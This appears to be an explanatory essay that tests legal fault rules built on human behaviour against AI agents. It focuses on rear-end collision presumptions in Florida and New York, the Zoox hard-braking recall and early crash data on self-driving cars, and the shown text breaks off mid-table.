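# Legal fault rules that assume human behaviour, and what happens when AI agents act differently

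## What fault rules assume about people, and how to test one against a machine

A fault rule is a legal rule that assigns responsibility for a loss by judging someone's conduct or state of mind. Judges and legislators made most of these rules with people in mind, and many depend on a behavioural assumption, which is a claim about how people usually act that makes the rule sensible. Some losses now involve AI agents, which are software systems that choose and carry out actions with little human direction. Examples include self-driving systems, trading programs and chatbots that deal with customers. When an AI agent acts differently from people, a rule based on human habits may assign responsibility to the wrong party.

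Suppose a woman driving through town brakes hard because a child runs into the road, and the car behind hits hers. Elsewhere, a self-driving car brakes just as hard on seeing a shadow that its software has classified as an obstacle. The road ahead is empty, and the car behind hits it too. Hardly anyone would ask whether the woman had a reason to stop, since people seldom brake hard in traffic for nothing. That is the first question to ask about the self-driving car, and engineers at the company that runs it are best placed to answer.

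### The elements of negligence

Both crashes would most likely reach a court as negligence claims. Negligence means causing harm by failing to take the care that the law requires, and the person suing normally has to prove each part of it. *Colletta P. Clampitt v. D.J. Spencer Sales* (2001), a highway collision case in the Supreme Court of Florida, lists the parts as duty of care, breach of that duty, causation and damages. English lawyers divide the claim slightly differently. The law firm A&O Shearman's *AI liability* lists duty, breach, loss caused by the breach, and sufficient foreseeability of that loss.

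Duty is easy to establish on the road, because drivers owe care to other road users. Damage is the injury or the bent metal. Causation usually depends on whether the harm would have happened without the breach, which is called the "but for" test. In the woman's case, only breach is in question, and the facts about the child quickly resolve it. For the self-driving car, breach and causation both take much more work to establish, because someone has to find out why the software misread the shadow and whether more careful testing would have caught the error.

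Courts judge breach by the reasonable person standard, which compares what the defendant did with what a careful ordinary person would have done. CALI's *Negligence*, a chapter of an American torts casebook, reprints the classic statement of the standard from an 1856 English case, *Blyth v. Birmingham Waterworks*. A fire plug gave way in an extreme frost, and water flooded a house. Baron Alderson asked what a reasonable man would do when guided by "those considerations which ordinarily regulate the conduct of human affairs". Such a man would prepare only for the frosts of ordinary years, so the waterworks won. The judge applied this human standard even though the defendant was a company.

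A later American case expresses the same inquiry in algebra. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, Judge Learned Hand made the owner's duty depend on the probability of the accident (P), the gravity of the injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Omitting a precaution is careless when B < PL. The inequality doesn't refer to a human mind, which is one reason to expect negligence to extend to machines. Assigning values to its terms can still be awkward. If engineers tune the car to ignore more shadows, they may also raise the chance that it ignores a child, and that added risk counts toward B along with the engineers' wages.

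### Standards and presumptions

Reasonable care is a standard, which means the law states it in general words and courts decide case by case what it requires. The Wisconsin jury instruction in the CALI chapter defines ordinary care as what "a reasonable person would use in similar circumstances" and leaves the jury to apply that definition to the facts. The test is also external. Open Casebook's *The Modern Negligence Standard* reproduces a passage in which Oliver Wendell Holmes imagines a defendant who swears that he thought carefully about what a prudent man would do, and then did it. His testimony does not help him, because the jurors decide whether the conduct was prudent. On this view, a machine's lack of inner deliberation for a court to examine matters less than one might expect.

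A presumption treats a fact as proved unless the other side brings evidence against it, so it settles the usual case in advance. Broadfoot's *Presumptions Under Arizona Law* gives the general form, in which a party proves facts A and B and the court takes fact C as established. In Arizona, for example, someone who shows that a person has stayed away from home for five years in a row need not prove that the person died. Jurors might have inferred the death anyway, but a presumption has legal force that an inference lacks. Car crash law uses presumptions too, such as Florida's presumption that the rear driver in a rear-end collision was careless.

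Lawyers have long disagreed about how much evidence it takes to undo a presumption. James Thayer, a nineteenth-century Harvard professor, argued that a presumption bursts like a bubble once the opponent produces contrary evidence, and the jury then weighs the bare facts. Edmund Morgan objected that even testimony nobody believes would burst it, leaving nothing for a plaintiff who had no other proof. He wanted the opponent to have to persuade the jury. Florida's courts follow a version of Thayer's theory but require evidence that "fairly and reasonably tends to show" that the real fact is otherwise. The choice of rule could matter a good deal when the opponent is a company with a full sensor log and engineers to interpret it.

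### Why a presumption exists

In *Presuming and Pleading*, Cleary (1959) found that courts divide the burden of proof based on probability, fairness and policy. Lawyers usually give the same three reasons for presumptions.

Probability is the easiest to see. Properly posted letters nearly always arrive, so a court presumes that this one did. Cleary calls the underlying estimate "wholly nonstatistical". A judge forms a view of what normally happens and puts the burden on whoever gains by departing from the "supposed norm". Fairness, in his account, is mainly about who holds the evidence. Broadfoot gives the example of a parcel that arrives damaged after several carriers have handled it in turn. The sender cannot know who damaged it, so the law presumes that the last carrier did and leaves that carrier to explain. Policy covers results that a court wants for their own sake. In *Summers v. Tice*,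 two hunters fired at the same bird and a shot hit their companion in the eye. The court required each hunter to prove that his own shot was harmless. Neither could, because both guns held identical shot, so the court had in effect decided who should bear the loss when nobody could know who caused it.

Of these reasons, only probability is directly a claim about behaviour. It depends on what postal workers, drivers or employees generally do, and it can be false of a machine. Access to evidence depends on who keeps the records, and the operator of a self-driving car may well keep far better records than any human driver. Replacing the driver with software could therefore weaken the probability reason for a presumption and strengthen the evidence reason. Many presumptions rest on more than one reason, as Broadfoot points out, so a rule is not necessarily unjustified for machines just because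 its behavioural claim is false of them.

Cleary also warns that a probability depends on which cases are counted. Most people pay their bills, so a bill picked at random has probably been paid, but creditors seldom sue over paid bills, so one that has reached court is probably unpaid. He thought the litigated cases were the better guide, and noticed that courts switch between the two groups without explaining why. The same distinction matters for machines. Only a few in every million of a car's stops might be false, yet false stops could still make up a sizeable share of the crashes in which another car hits it from behind, because the driver behind sees no hazard and so has no warning that the car is about to stop.

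### Finding a person to hold responsible

The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, explains that AI systems have no separate legal personality, so a claimant cannot sue the system and has to find a person or company to answer for what it did. When a delivery driver brakes carelessly, the employer is usually vicariously liable, meaning liable for the driver's wrong. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that vicarious liability doesn't cover harm done by an AI system itself, because it applies only where the person who did the harm is personally liable, and software never is. An employer can still be liable for an employee who misuses an AI tool. Hospitals and employers also owe some duties that they cannot delegate, and may have to pay when a tool harms a patient or worker even though they chose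 and used it carefully.

In most other cases the claimant has to redescribe what went wrong. Instead of saying that the car braked carelessly, the claimant might say that the company tested the braking software carelessly, released it too soon or ignored earlier reports. Several companies may be involved, with one preparing the training data, another building the underlying model and a third turning it into a product. The deployer, the company or person who puts the AI agent to work, may be a fourth possible defendant.

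Sometimes nobody is at fault. The Law Commission imagines a household robot, tested rigorously and to every applicable standard, that injures an infant while cleaning, for reasons nobody can discover. If the makers took every reasonable precaution, they breached no duty and the family's negligence claim fails. Arguing that they could not have foreseen the injury is a weaker defence, since English law can treat even a very small risk as foreseeable and does not require anyone to foresee the exact mechanism. The Commission calls the lack of anyone liable a "liability gap", though it adds that the law already leaves many accidents caused by humans without anyone to pay for them. Strict liability, which needs no proof of fault, fills part of the gap in Britain. It can cover AI inside a physical product such as a car, but generally not software on its own.

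### The dispute over negligence

The Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce issued in July 2026, is the fullest semi-official answer to whether negligence law can cope with AI. The 130-page statement covers non-deliberate harm under English private law. The Taskforce is an industry-led group backed by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of the most senior judges in England. Six barristers wrote the text after consulting a wider group of academics and practitioners. Matthew Lavy KC led the drafting, with Richard Munden, Lucy McCormick, Iain Munro, Isabel Barter and Jacob Turner.

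The Statement does not bind any court, as the law firm Mills & Reeve notes. It may still influence courts, which have cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities, according to Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*. Lavy told the Law Gazette that the drafters set out the law as it stands and "deliberately avoided" saying what it should be.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous" and finds "no conceptual reason" why negligence should not apply to the harm it causes. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) lists what the taskforce sees as the real sources of uncertainty: unpredictable outputs, opaque reasoning and limited control by the user. The taskforce considers none of these worse than problems judges have met before. For cases where nobody can prove what caused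 a harm, for instance, it points to *Fairchild* (2002), in which the House of Lords accepted proof that a defendant had materially increased the risk. It also compares an autonomous system to a child, in response to the objection that the system's own decision might break the link between a careless company and the victim. As Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) reports the comparison, a child's act does not usually break the chain of causation, even when it is deliberate.

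The drafters are less sure about the most autonomous systems, and two law firms draw somewhat different conclusions from that part of their work. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* stresses that a developer's exposure to liability grows as the human user does less. A&O Shearman reports that courts may find it hard to hold AI providers liable at higher levels of autonomy unless tort law develops. Both can be right, because when the user plays no part, the developer is the obvious remaining defendant, but the claimant still has to prove that the developer was careless.

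Others doubt that negligence can still compare the defendant with a careful human being when no human being was driving, answering or trading. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, describes the general objection that doctrines developed around human conduct might not work for AI. Lior rejects it, and argues in a post for Oxford Law Blogs (2024) that tort law has always had to balance consumer safety against support for a new industry, and can do so again. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, is closer to the sceptics. He writes mostly about systems more capable than today's, and expects them to call into question "fundamental assumptions in legal theory and doctrine". One reason he gives is that the motives of AI agents may differ markedly from those of people and companies, so a threat of sanctions might not deter them.

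Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, describe an "agency gap" between human agents and agents built on language models. Slightly rewording a request can change what these systems do, and irrelevant context can cause them to make mistakes. The studies they cite for those two traits date from 2023 and 2024, and models have changed a great deal since, so the current size of the gap needs to be measured for each system. Still, a court that asks what an employee would have done can usually assume that the employee would do much the same tomorrow, whereas it needs to check before assuming this about software.

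The Taskforce has the stronger argument on the question it set itself. A court can apply the elements of negligence to a company that built or deployed a machine, because people do the designing, testing and supervising, and judges have long experience of assessing such work. The sceptics' point still holds for rules that contain a ready-made answer drawn from human experience. A standard leaves the court to decide afresh what care required, but a presumption, or a doctrine that excuses people because of how they react under pressure, relies on an existing assumption about human behaviour. Each of these rules has to be examined separately to see whether its assumption is still accurate.

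### Four questions and three verdicts

The test for each rule consists of four questions:

1. What behaviour does the rule assume?
2. Whose behaviour is it: the actor's, the victim's, or that of the person relying on the actor?
3. Does the machine behave that way?
4. If not, can the rule's own exceptions absorb the difference?

The second question is easy to skip, and skipping it causes mistakes. A rule may assume something about the human driver following a self-driving car, or about a customer reading a chatbot's answer, and that assumption may still hold when the machine behaves oddly. The third question is factual, and a software update can change the answer.

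A rule *holds* if the machine behaves as the rule assumes, or if the assumption is about a person who still behaves that way when dealing with a machine. It *holds with new facts* if the machine behaves differently but the rule can account for the difference once the court has evidence it didn't need before. It *fails* if the machine behaves differently and no exception covers the difference, so someone bears a loss because of a false assumption. A presumption that also rests on access to evidence may not fail even then, because it still makes the party with the records explain what happened.

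The law has revised a rule about non-human behaviour before. As Cleary tells it, the old common law gave every dog one free bite because dogs were not generally dangerous and an owner had no reason to expect the first attack. That assumption about the actor was false of the dogs that bit postmen. The rule made an exception for owners who had notice of a vicious temper, but this did not help the first victim, so the rule failed the test above for those victims. In Cleary's telling, the postmen complain to the legislature, which removes the notice requirement and adds exceptions for people who torment a dog or trespass on its owner's land. The wording of those exceptions still mattered. Under the Massachusetts statute, a child aged two and a quarter had to prove that he or she had not been teasing the dog, while a victim in Kentucky could begin a case with only the bite and the owner's name.

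The woman who braked for the child is an example of the other kind of rule. American courts soften the reasonable person standard for people in a sudden emergency. New York's highest court explained why in *Lifson v. City of Syracuse* (2011), which the CALI chapter includes. Someone who has little or no time to think, or is too disturbed to weigh the alternatives, "cannot reasonably be held to the same accuracy of judgment" as someone with time to reflect. The court had earlier let a driver who hit a child running into the street rely on this emergency doctrine. In *Lifson*, it refused to let a driver blinded by low sun do the same, because he should have expected glare on a clear afternoon.

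The emergency doctrine assumes that sudden danger deprives the actor of time and composure. A self-driving system does not panic, and the company behind it had months or years to decide what the car should do when a child runs out, so on the third question the assumption is false. But the doctrine can still be applied, because it has limits that address these facts. It does not protect anyone who created the emergency, and a hazard that exists only in the car's software looks like a plain case of that. It also does not cover a danger that the actor should have anticipated, which for a company that builds cars to drive through towns must include children in the road. A court that applied those limits would return to ordinary care in both situations, provided that it had the sensor record to show whether anything was there and the test history to show what the company had prepared for.

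## Deciding a rear-end crash when the car in front drives itself

Florida and New York both presume that a driver who runs into the vehicle ahead was negligent, so a driver who hits a self-driving car that braked for a shadow has to explain the crash. An unexplained stop by the car in front can sometimes serve as the explanation. The two states differ on when it does, and New York's appeal courts do not fully agree with each other.

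### Florida and the arbitrary stop

Florida law now presumes that the rear driver's negligence was the sole cause of a rear-end crash. The presumption exists because the front driver seldom knows why the crash happened. In *Birge v. Charron* (2012), the Supreme Court of Florida described an early case in which a taxi hit the back of a married couple's car after they had been stopped in a line of traffic for two or three minutes. The taxi company never explained why, and the trial judge ruled in its favour because the couple had no evidence of carelessness. An appeal court applied the presumption and ordered a new trial.

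*The Front to Back of the Rear-End Rebuttable Presumption of Negligence*, a guide by the law firm RumbergerKirk, lists a few recognised ways to rebut this presumption: a mechanical failure in the rear vehicle, a sudden and unexpected stop or lane change ahead, and a vehicle standing illegally in the road. If a self-driving car brakes for a shadow and is hit from behind, the braking would have to count as a sudden and unexpected stop for the rear driver to rebut the presumption.

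The leading case on such stops is the Supreme Court of Florida's *Eppler v. Tarmac America, Inc.* (2000). Sybil Eppler's station wagon was waiting at a red light with a cement mixer ten or eleven feet behind it. The mixer's driver said that the light changed, everyone accelerated, and he had been in second gear for three or four seconds when she slammed on her brakes for no reason. She testified that she had not yet moved. The jury found for the mixer's owner, and Eppler argued on appeal that, because of the presumption, the judge should have ruled for her without sending the case to the jury. The court disagreed because it considered an "abrupt and arbitrary" stop in accelerating traffic "a classic surprise".

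The judges had to distinguish *Tacher v. Asmus*, in which a car also stopped suddenly just after a light turned green, and the driver who hit it lost. Vehicles crossing a busy intersection often have to brake for pedestrians, ambulances or someone running a red light, so a following driver should be ready for it. The facts of the two cases are very close, but the truck driver in *Eppler* swore there was no reason for the stop. Justice Pariente dissented because a rear driver could then escape the presumption simply by failing to notice why the car ahead stopped. She would have found the truck driver negligent and let the jury reduce Eppler's damages if Eppler had stopped without a good reason.

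Her objection is stronger when both drivers are human, because "no reason" then often means only that the rear driver didn't see one, and nobody can check. A self-driving car records what its software was reacting to, so a court can find out whether there was a reason.

Florida's courts have stayed strict about intersections. *Fonger v. Nall*, a note by the law firm Marshall Dennehey on a 2019 appeal, describes a sedan that stopped at a green light for no apparent reason. The car behind it stopped in time, but a third car hit the second. The third driver could not rebut the presumption, because drivers should expect sudden stops at intersections.

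*Birge* comes closest to a false stop by a machine. On the version of events most favourable to Crystal Charron, a passenger on the motorcycle behind, Warren Birge was driving at 35 mph on an open road when he slammed on his brakes with no traffic or signal to stop for. The motorcycle, which was following at a reasonable distance, flipped over as its driver tried to avoid him, throwing Charron onto the road. Other evidence suggested that the motorcycle was too close and that Birge had only slowed for a merging vehicle. The trial judge dismissed Charron's claim because of the presumption against the motorcyclist, but the Supreme Court held that a jury should hear it. Evidence that the front driver was negligent rebuts the presumption, even if the rear driver was negligent too. The jury may then infer that the rear driver was careless, but does not have to. The court added that drivers owe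 reasonable care to the people behind them as well as those ahead. A rear driver who sues can still recover nothing, because a 2023 change in Florida law bars most negligence claimants who are more than half at fault.

### New York and the bare claim of a sudden stop

The Second Department of New York's Appellate Division, an intermediate appeal court, was stricter in *Brindisi v ARJ Transportation, Inc* (2026). Darren Brindisi swore that he had stopped for traffic when the company's vehicle hit his. Its driver swore that Brindisi had stopped suddenly for no apparent reason, and that nobody in front of him had been slowing or stopping. The judges treated this as only a claim of a sudden stop and gave Brindisi judgment on liability without a trial. The company could still argue later that his own carelessness should reduce his damages.

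Ten months earlier, the same court had reached the opposite result on a very similar affidavit. In *Correa v Cannon* (2025), a driver who hit a car on the Van Wyck Expressway in Queens swore that the car had stopped in the middle of its lane for no apparent reason, and that was enough to send liability to trial. *In New York A Sudden Stop On Highway Provides Non-Negligent Explanation* (2026), by Lewis Brisbois, the firm that won the appeal, explains the result by the type of road, since a driver on a highway can generally expect the traffic ahead to keep moving. The firm says the same of some stops at green lights, but the Florida court decided the opposite in *Fonger*. The highway explanation is plausible, although the *Brindisi* opinion neither describes the road nor mentions *Correa*.

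A decision by New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, supports the highway distinction. In *Tutrani v County of Suffolk* (2008), a police officer changing lanes in rush-hour traffic slowed from about 40 mph to 1 or 2 mph. Pamela Tutrani, behind him, stopped just in time, and the next driver hit her. The jury found the officer and that driver equally at fault. The court held that the rear driver's negligence did not absolve the officer and that the jury was entitled to its verdict, because drivers on a busy highway "could reasonably expect that traffic would continue unimpeded".

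The Fourth Department applies the exception generously. In *Gallt v. Nelk* (2025), a man pushing a disabled car along the Thruway moved it partly into the right-hand lane. A minivan driver braked for him, and a pickup truck pushed the minivan into him. The court held that the sudden stop might excuse the pickup's driver, even though the minivan's driver had a real reason to stop. It also dismissed the injured man's claim against the minivan's driver. A rear driver can therefore have an excuse even when the front driver did nothing wrong.

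People inside the front car can sue its driver as well. In *Saintsimon-Jeanty v Uber USA* (2026), decided a week after *Brindisi*, another car hit an Uber from behind and injured a passenger. The Uber driver said he had stopped at a red light. The driver behind said the intersection had no light and the Uber had stopped for no apparent reason. The Second Department kept the Uber driver in the case, and this time listed "a sudden, unexplained stop" among the explanations a rear driver can offer. A month earlier, in *Tzaquitzal v Metropolitan Trucking, Inc* (2026), it had said that following drivers must anticipate stops that traffic conditions make foreseeable, but that the front driver has a duty not to stop suddenly without proper signalling. A robotaxi passenger could rely on both decisions against the company that runs the car.

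### What the presumption takes for granted

One of the two behavioural assumptions behind the presumption is that the following driver controls the gap, which is true whatever is driving the car in front. Tyson & Mendes, another law firm, gives deterrence as a reason for the rule, because the prospect of liability encourages rear drivers to keep a safe distance. That reason also still applies, at least while people drive the cars behind.

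The other assumption is that leading drivers rarely brake hard without a reason that others can see. If that is true, most people who hit the car in front were too close or not paying attention, and followers can often see the hazard and brake early. They can't do that when the car ahead brakes for a hazard that doesn't exist. We would need crash and claims records to know how often self-driving cars do this, but in each crash where it happens, the assumption is wrong about the leading vehicle.

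The evidentiary reason for the presumption may even favour the following driver, because a self-driving car usually has rear-facing sensors. Its operator may know the following vehicle's speed and distance more precisely than that vehicle's driver does.

### How much room the follower needed

Whether a careful driver could have avoided the crash is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose both cars are travelling at the same speed, v, and the one in front brakes to a standstill. The follower travels some distance before reacting, then needs a further distance to stop. The leader also travels some way while braking, which gives the follower that much extra room. So:

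Required gap = v × reaction time + v²/(2 × follower braking) − v²/(2 × leader braking)

A driver travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph) who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 30 m before braking. If he then brakes at 6 m/s², he needs another 33 m to stop. The table shows what happens as the car in front brakes harder, for a driver two seconds behind it (40 m) and one 1.6 seconds behind (32 m).

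| Leader's braking | Gap needed | Follower at 40 m | Follower at 32 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 30 m | stops with 10 m to spare | stops with 2 m to spare |
| 8 m/s² | about 38 m | stops with under 2 m to spare | hits at about 9 m/s |
| 9 m/s² | about 41 m | hits at about 4 m/s | hits at about 10 m/s |

Many driving instructors teach the two-second gap. That is enough if the car in front brakes at 8 m/s², but just too short if it brakes at 9 m/s², which is close to the limit of ordinary tyres on a dry road. A driver 1.6 seconds behind is safe if the car in front brakes as hard as he can, but not if it brakes much harder. Many people would say he was following a little closely, but not recklessly.

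The same method helps with causation. If the leader had braked at only 4 m/s², the follower would have needed a gap of about 14 m. A driver who was 32 m behind and hit a leader braking at 8 m/s² would have stopped in time if the leader had braked half as hard. The follower also needs less room when the braking is brief. If the leader brakes at 8 m/s² for one second and then continues at its reduced speed, a gap of about 13 m is enough. A collision after such a brief false stop would suggest that the follower was far too close or was not looking.

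Engineers have written this calculation into a rule for driving software. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, set out a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, developed at the driving-technology company Mobileye. They present it as an interpretation of the duty of care in tort law, built from five common-sense rules, of which the first is not to hit someone from behind. The safe distance in the model is:

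d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B)

*v*₁ and *v*₂ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and *ρ* is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at a rate of up to *a* while it is responding, and must then brake at *b* or more. *B* is the hardest braking expected of the front car. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. With equal speeds and no acceleration, the formula reduces to the one above. The acceleration term matters when traffic is speeding up, as it was in *Eppler*. If the follower in the table accelerates at 2 m/s² while reacting to a leader that brakes at 8 m/s², the gap needed rises from 38 m to 51 m. Without that acceleration, software that responds in half a second needs only 18 m.

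When the gap falls below d, the rear car must begin braking within its response time and keep braking until it has stopped or the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this will never hit the one ahead, provided the front car does not reverse or brake harder than B. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) supports this result by using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion, to prove that no collisions occur along the direction of travel.

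The formula does not depend on why the front car braked. If the rear car was too close and failed to respond properly, it is responsible under the model, even when the car in front stopped for a shadow. This is much closer to *Brindisi* and Justice Pariente's dissent than to Florida's exception for arbitrary stops. The model protects the follower only when the front car brakes harder than B. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that the follower cannot know the true value of B for the car ahead. If B were infinite, every driver would have to treat the car in front as if it had already stopped. At 20 m/s that would require a gap of 63 m, and traffic would not flow normally. If B is set too low, more real stops exceed it and fall outside the model's guarantee.

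They want regulators to choose the value, because it would define what any driver, human or robotic, may assume about other road users. A court could then compare the leading car's braking log with the official limit. The court would still have to decide whether braking within the limit for no reason was careless.

### The Zoox crashes and recall

Two crashes in April 2024 show what such a claim might involve. Zoox, Amazon's self-driving subsidiary, was testing its software in converted Toyota Highlanders with safety drivers on board. It described both crashes in the *Chronology* it filed with the later recall. In Las Vegas on 24 April, a motorcyclist accelerated behind one of the cars, apparently to overtake, and ran into it when the software braked "unnecessarily hard" for a nearby cyclist. In San Francisco four days later, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind another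 Zoox car and crossed from the left side of the car's lane to the right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and the motorcycle hit the car. The car had just moved off from a green light, and the federal crash report, NHTSA's *Report 30610-7589*, gives its speed as 7 mph.

The San Francisco stop is especially hard to compare with human driving because the software braked in response to the motorcycle that then hit the car. A person who noticed a motorcycle closing in from behind would have little reason to brake.

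On 10 May 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened an inquiry into rear-end collisions involving Zoox vehicles. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2024) records two crashes, both in daylight with the software driving, in which the riders had minor injuries. The agency asked Zoox for data on hard braking by the system, and Zoox selected the events using thresholds such as the rate of deceleration. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), which closed the inquiry, concludes that Zoox vehicles contributed to four collisions. All four involved a vulnerable road user, a category that includes cyclists and motorcyclists, and three caused injuries.

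Zoox filed a recall covering 258 vehicles on 13 March 2025, and NHTSA closed its inquiry at the end of that month. The repair was a software update that Zoox had already installed. The company had finished updating the driverless vehicles by 7 November 2024, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Hard Braking* (2025). The update addressed two faults, which Shepardson and Sophia described for Reuters. The software could overreact to a cyclist in or near an adjacent crosswalk when the light had just turned green, and it could wrongly predict a crash when a motorcycle or bicycle approached quickly from behind.

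### Why the recall does not decide a civil claim

The recall would help either motorcyclist. Under rules like Florida's, evidence that the car braked hard without need could help show that the company was careless, and so remove the presumption against the rider. In New York, it could be the supporting evidence that the driver in *Brindisi* lacked. But the crashes happened in Nevada and California, so Florida's and New York's rules would not necessarily apply.

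After a finding about the car, the claimant still has most of the claim to prove. NHTSA considers whether a defect across a fleet poses an unreasonable risk to safety. A civil court has to decide whether the company failed to take care, by whatever standard it applies to driving software, and whether that failure caused this injury. Software can have a fault that careful testing would not have found. The claimant must also show that the car was running the affected version and that the fault operated in that crash, which Zoox largely concedes in its own chronology for the two crashes in April 2024.

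Zoox did not concede that it had been negligent. It told the regulator that, in its preliminary view, neither problem was a defect, because the situations were rare and the likely harm was minor. It said it filed the recall "in light of NHTSA's position" and for transparency. At trial, its lawyers would probably object to evidence of the software update, because American courts generally do not let a claimant use later safety improvements to prove earlier negligence.

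The recall also leaves open whether the riders were careful. One was apparently speeding up to overtake, and the other was moving across the lane behind a car that had just set off. In *Tutrani*, the jury found that both the officer and the rear driver caused the crash. A jury could likewise find that both the rider and the company caused the crash, and divide the responsibility between them.

We found no 2025 or 2026 ruling on how the presumption applies when a self-driving car brakes with nothing in its way. That is weak evidence that no such case exists, because small injury claims often settle and many trial court orders are never published. All the New York decisions from those years described above involve human drivers.

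### The evidence a claims handler needs

The natural place to start is the braking log, which should record when braking began, how hard it was, how long it lasted, and whether the software or a safety driver commanded it. With those figures, the speeds and the gap, the calculation above can be repeated for the actual crash. Sometimes hard braking turns out to have mattered less than it seemed. At 7 mph a car stops in about 0.6 m at 8 m/s² and about 2.5 m at 2 m/s², so in the San Francisco crash, how hard the car braked would have changed the room the motorcyclist needed by less than two metres. It probably mattered more that the car stopped at all, when the rider had every reason to think it would keep going.

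The sensor data should show what the software reacted to. Claims handlers need both the software's list of detected objects and the raw camera or radar recordings, because a false detection can look like a real one in the list. If the car braked for a shadow, the recordings should show an empty road. A dashcam in the following vehicle, or an independent witness, provides a separate check on whether there was a hazard. In Las Vegas there was a cyclist, so the dispute would be about whether the cyclist's position called for such hard braking. In San Francisco the motorcycle was also real, but the software wrongly predicted where it would go.

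Rear-facing sensor data can show, for example, that the following driver had been too close for half a mile, or that he had moved in behind the car a second earlier and had no time to open a gap. This evidence can hurt the case of the person who requests it. The software version and the record of similar braking events show whether the company already knew of the problem. NHTSA's request to Zoox is a useful model because it covered hard braking across the fleet as well as the reported crashes.

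The company holds nearly all of this material. Government Technology points out that self-driving companies write their own crash reports, which are one-sided and could omit details. Cruise, then owned by General Motors, withheld video from state investigators after one of its robotaxis struck a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023. A claims handler should therefore ask for the recordings in writing within days of a crash and treat the company's published account as one party's version.

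The logs will often support the usual presumption that the rear driver was at fault. NHTSA's *Report 30610-10824* describes a Zoox vehicle in April 2025 that was gradually slowing for a red light when a passenger car hit it from behind. If the braking log and camera images match that description, the presumption applies as it would if a human had been driving the Zoox.

When a self-driving car stops for no reason, the presumption that the rear driver was at fault usually still applies. Florida's exception for arbitrary stops can cover such a stop on an open road, and so can New York's more generous treatment of highway stops. Even after a ruling like *Brindisi*, the company's share of the fault can reduce what the rear driver owes.

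The presumption is most likely to give the wrong result after a false stop at an intersection or on a city street, when the following driver has not seen the logs. A Florida court may hold that drivers should always expect sudden stops there, although the reasons given in *Tacher* were real hazards, namely pedestrians, emergency vehicles and drivers running red lights. A New York court may treat the driver's affidavit as a bare claim of a sudden stop. In either state, the driver could lose before learning that the road was empty. New York judges can already postpone summary judgment when the other side holds essential facts, and a braking log that only the company can read is a good reason to do so.

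## Using crash and claims records to check a presumption

How often a driver loses in that way depends on how often self-driving cars stop needlessly with someone close behind. A court would want a narrower figure, the percentage of rear-end crashes into cars running a given system that followed a needless stop. No company or regulator appears to publish it. Researchers have published a good deal about rear-end crashes in general, and some of their findings are easy to mistake for this figure.

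### What the early crash reports recorded

Since 2014 California has required companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to report their collisions, and most of the early research used those reports. In *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*, Song, Chitturi and Noyce (2021) studied 168 crashes from 2015 to 2019 in which the software had been driving. Rear-end crashes made up 62% of them. When the researchers broke each report into a sequence of events, the most representative pattern was a collision after the automated car had stopped. In 35% of the crashes the automated car had been yielding to another road user, so many of the stops had an obvious reason.

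Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, studied San Francisco alone. They found 145 crashes between December 2019 and November 2022 involving automated cars with a safety driver on board. The most common type, at 29%, was another vehicle hitting the automated car from behind. Rear-end crashes made up 27% of those that Uber reported for its human drivers in the city in 2020. These shares are close only when reports with no crash type are counted, and 42% of the test-car reports gave none for the automated car. Without such reports, the rear-end share is half for the test cars and about 31% for Uber. Uber's category also covers both drivers who were hit and drivers who hit someone else.

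Crashes that happened while a person was driving the test car by hand make a neater comparison group, and companies had to report those too. *Divergent Effects of Factors on Crashes under Autonomous and Conventional Driving Modes* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2021) covers 180 San Francisco crashes from 2018 to 2021. Rear-end crashes made up 59% of the 96 in autonomous mode and 40% of the 84 in manual mode. The odds that a crash was rear-end were 1.49 times as high when the automated car had been decelerating (95% interval 1.03 to 2.23). If half of the crashes without deceleration were rear-end, about 60% of those with deceleration would be.

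This is weak support for the idea that automated braking surprises following drivers. The calculation uses only crashes, so it cannot show whether deceleration increased the number of crashes per mile. Ren and colleagues also took the deceleration variable from records of test drivers taking over from the software, which would miss much ordinary braking. The variable also does not distinguish a stop for a pedestrian from a stop for a shadow.

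The most detailed early account came from the robotaxi company Waymo. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes every contact in 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, nearly all of it in 2019 with a trained operator at the wheel. Where the operator had taken over, Waymo simulated what the software would otherwise have done. There were 18 real contacts and 29 simulated ones. Sixteen of the 47 were rear-end events, and in 15 of those another vehicle struck the Waymo.

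In eight of those fifteen, the Waymo had stopped or was slowing gradually for a signal or traffic. In four it was waiting to turn right. In two it was travelling at a steady speed, once over a speed bump and once at the speed limit, when a car doing 23 mph over the limit hit it. In the remaining event, which was simulated, the Waymo braked almost to a stop in the middle of a left turn, and the description gives no reason for the braking.

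In the sixteenth event, also simulated, a human driver swerved in front of the Waymo and braked hard with nothing ahead, apparently out of hostility, and the Waymo touched the other car at 1 mph. No other driver in the rear-end group clearly stopped without a reason on the road.

### Why a share is not a rate

Most of these figures give one kind of crash as a share of all crashes. That share can rise because that kind of crash has become more common or because the others have become less common. In the following invented example, both fleets cover the same distance.

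| Invented figures | Human-driven cars | Machines |
|---|---|---|
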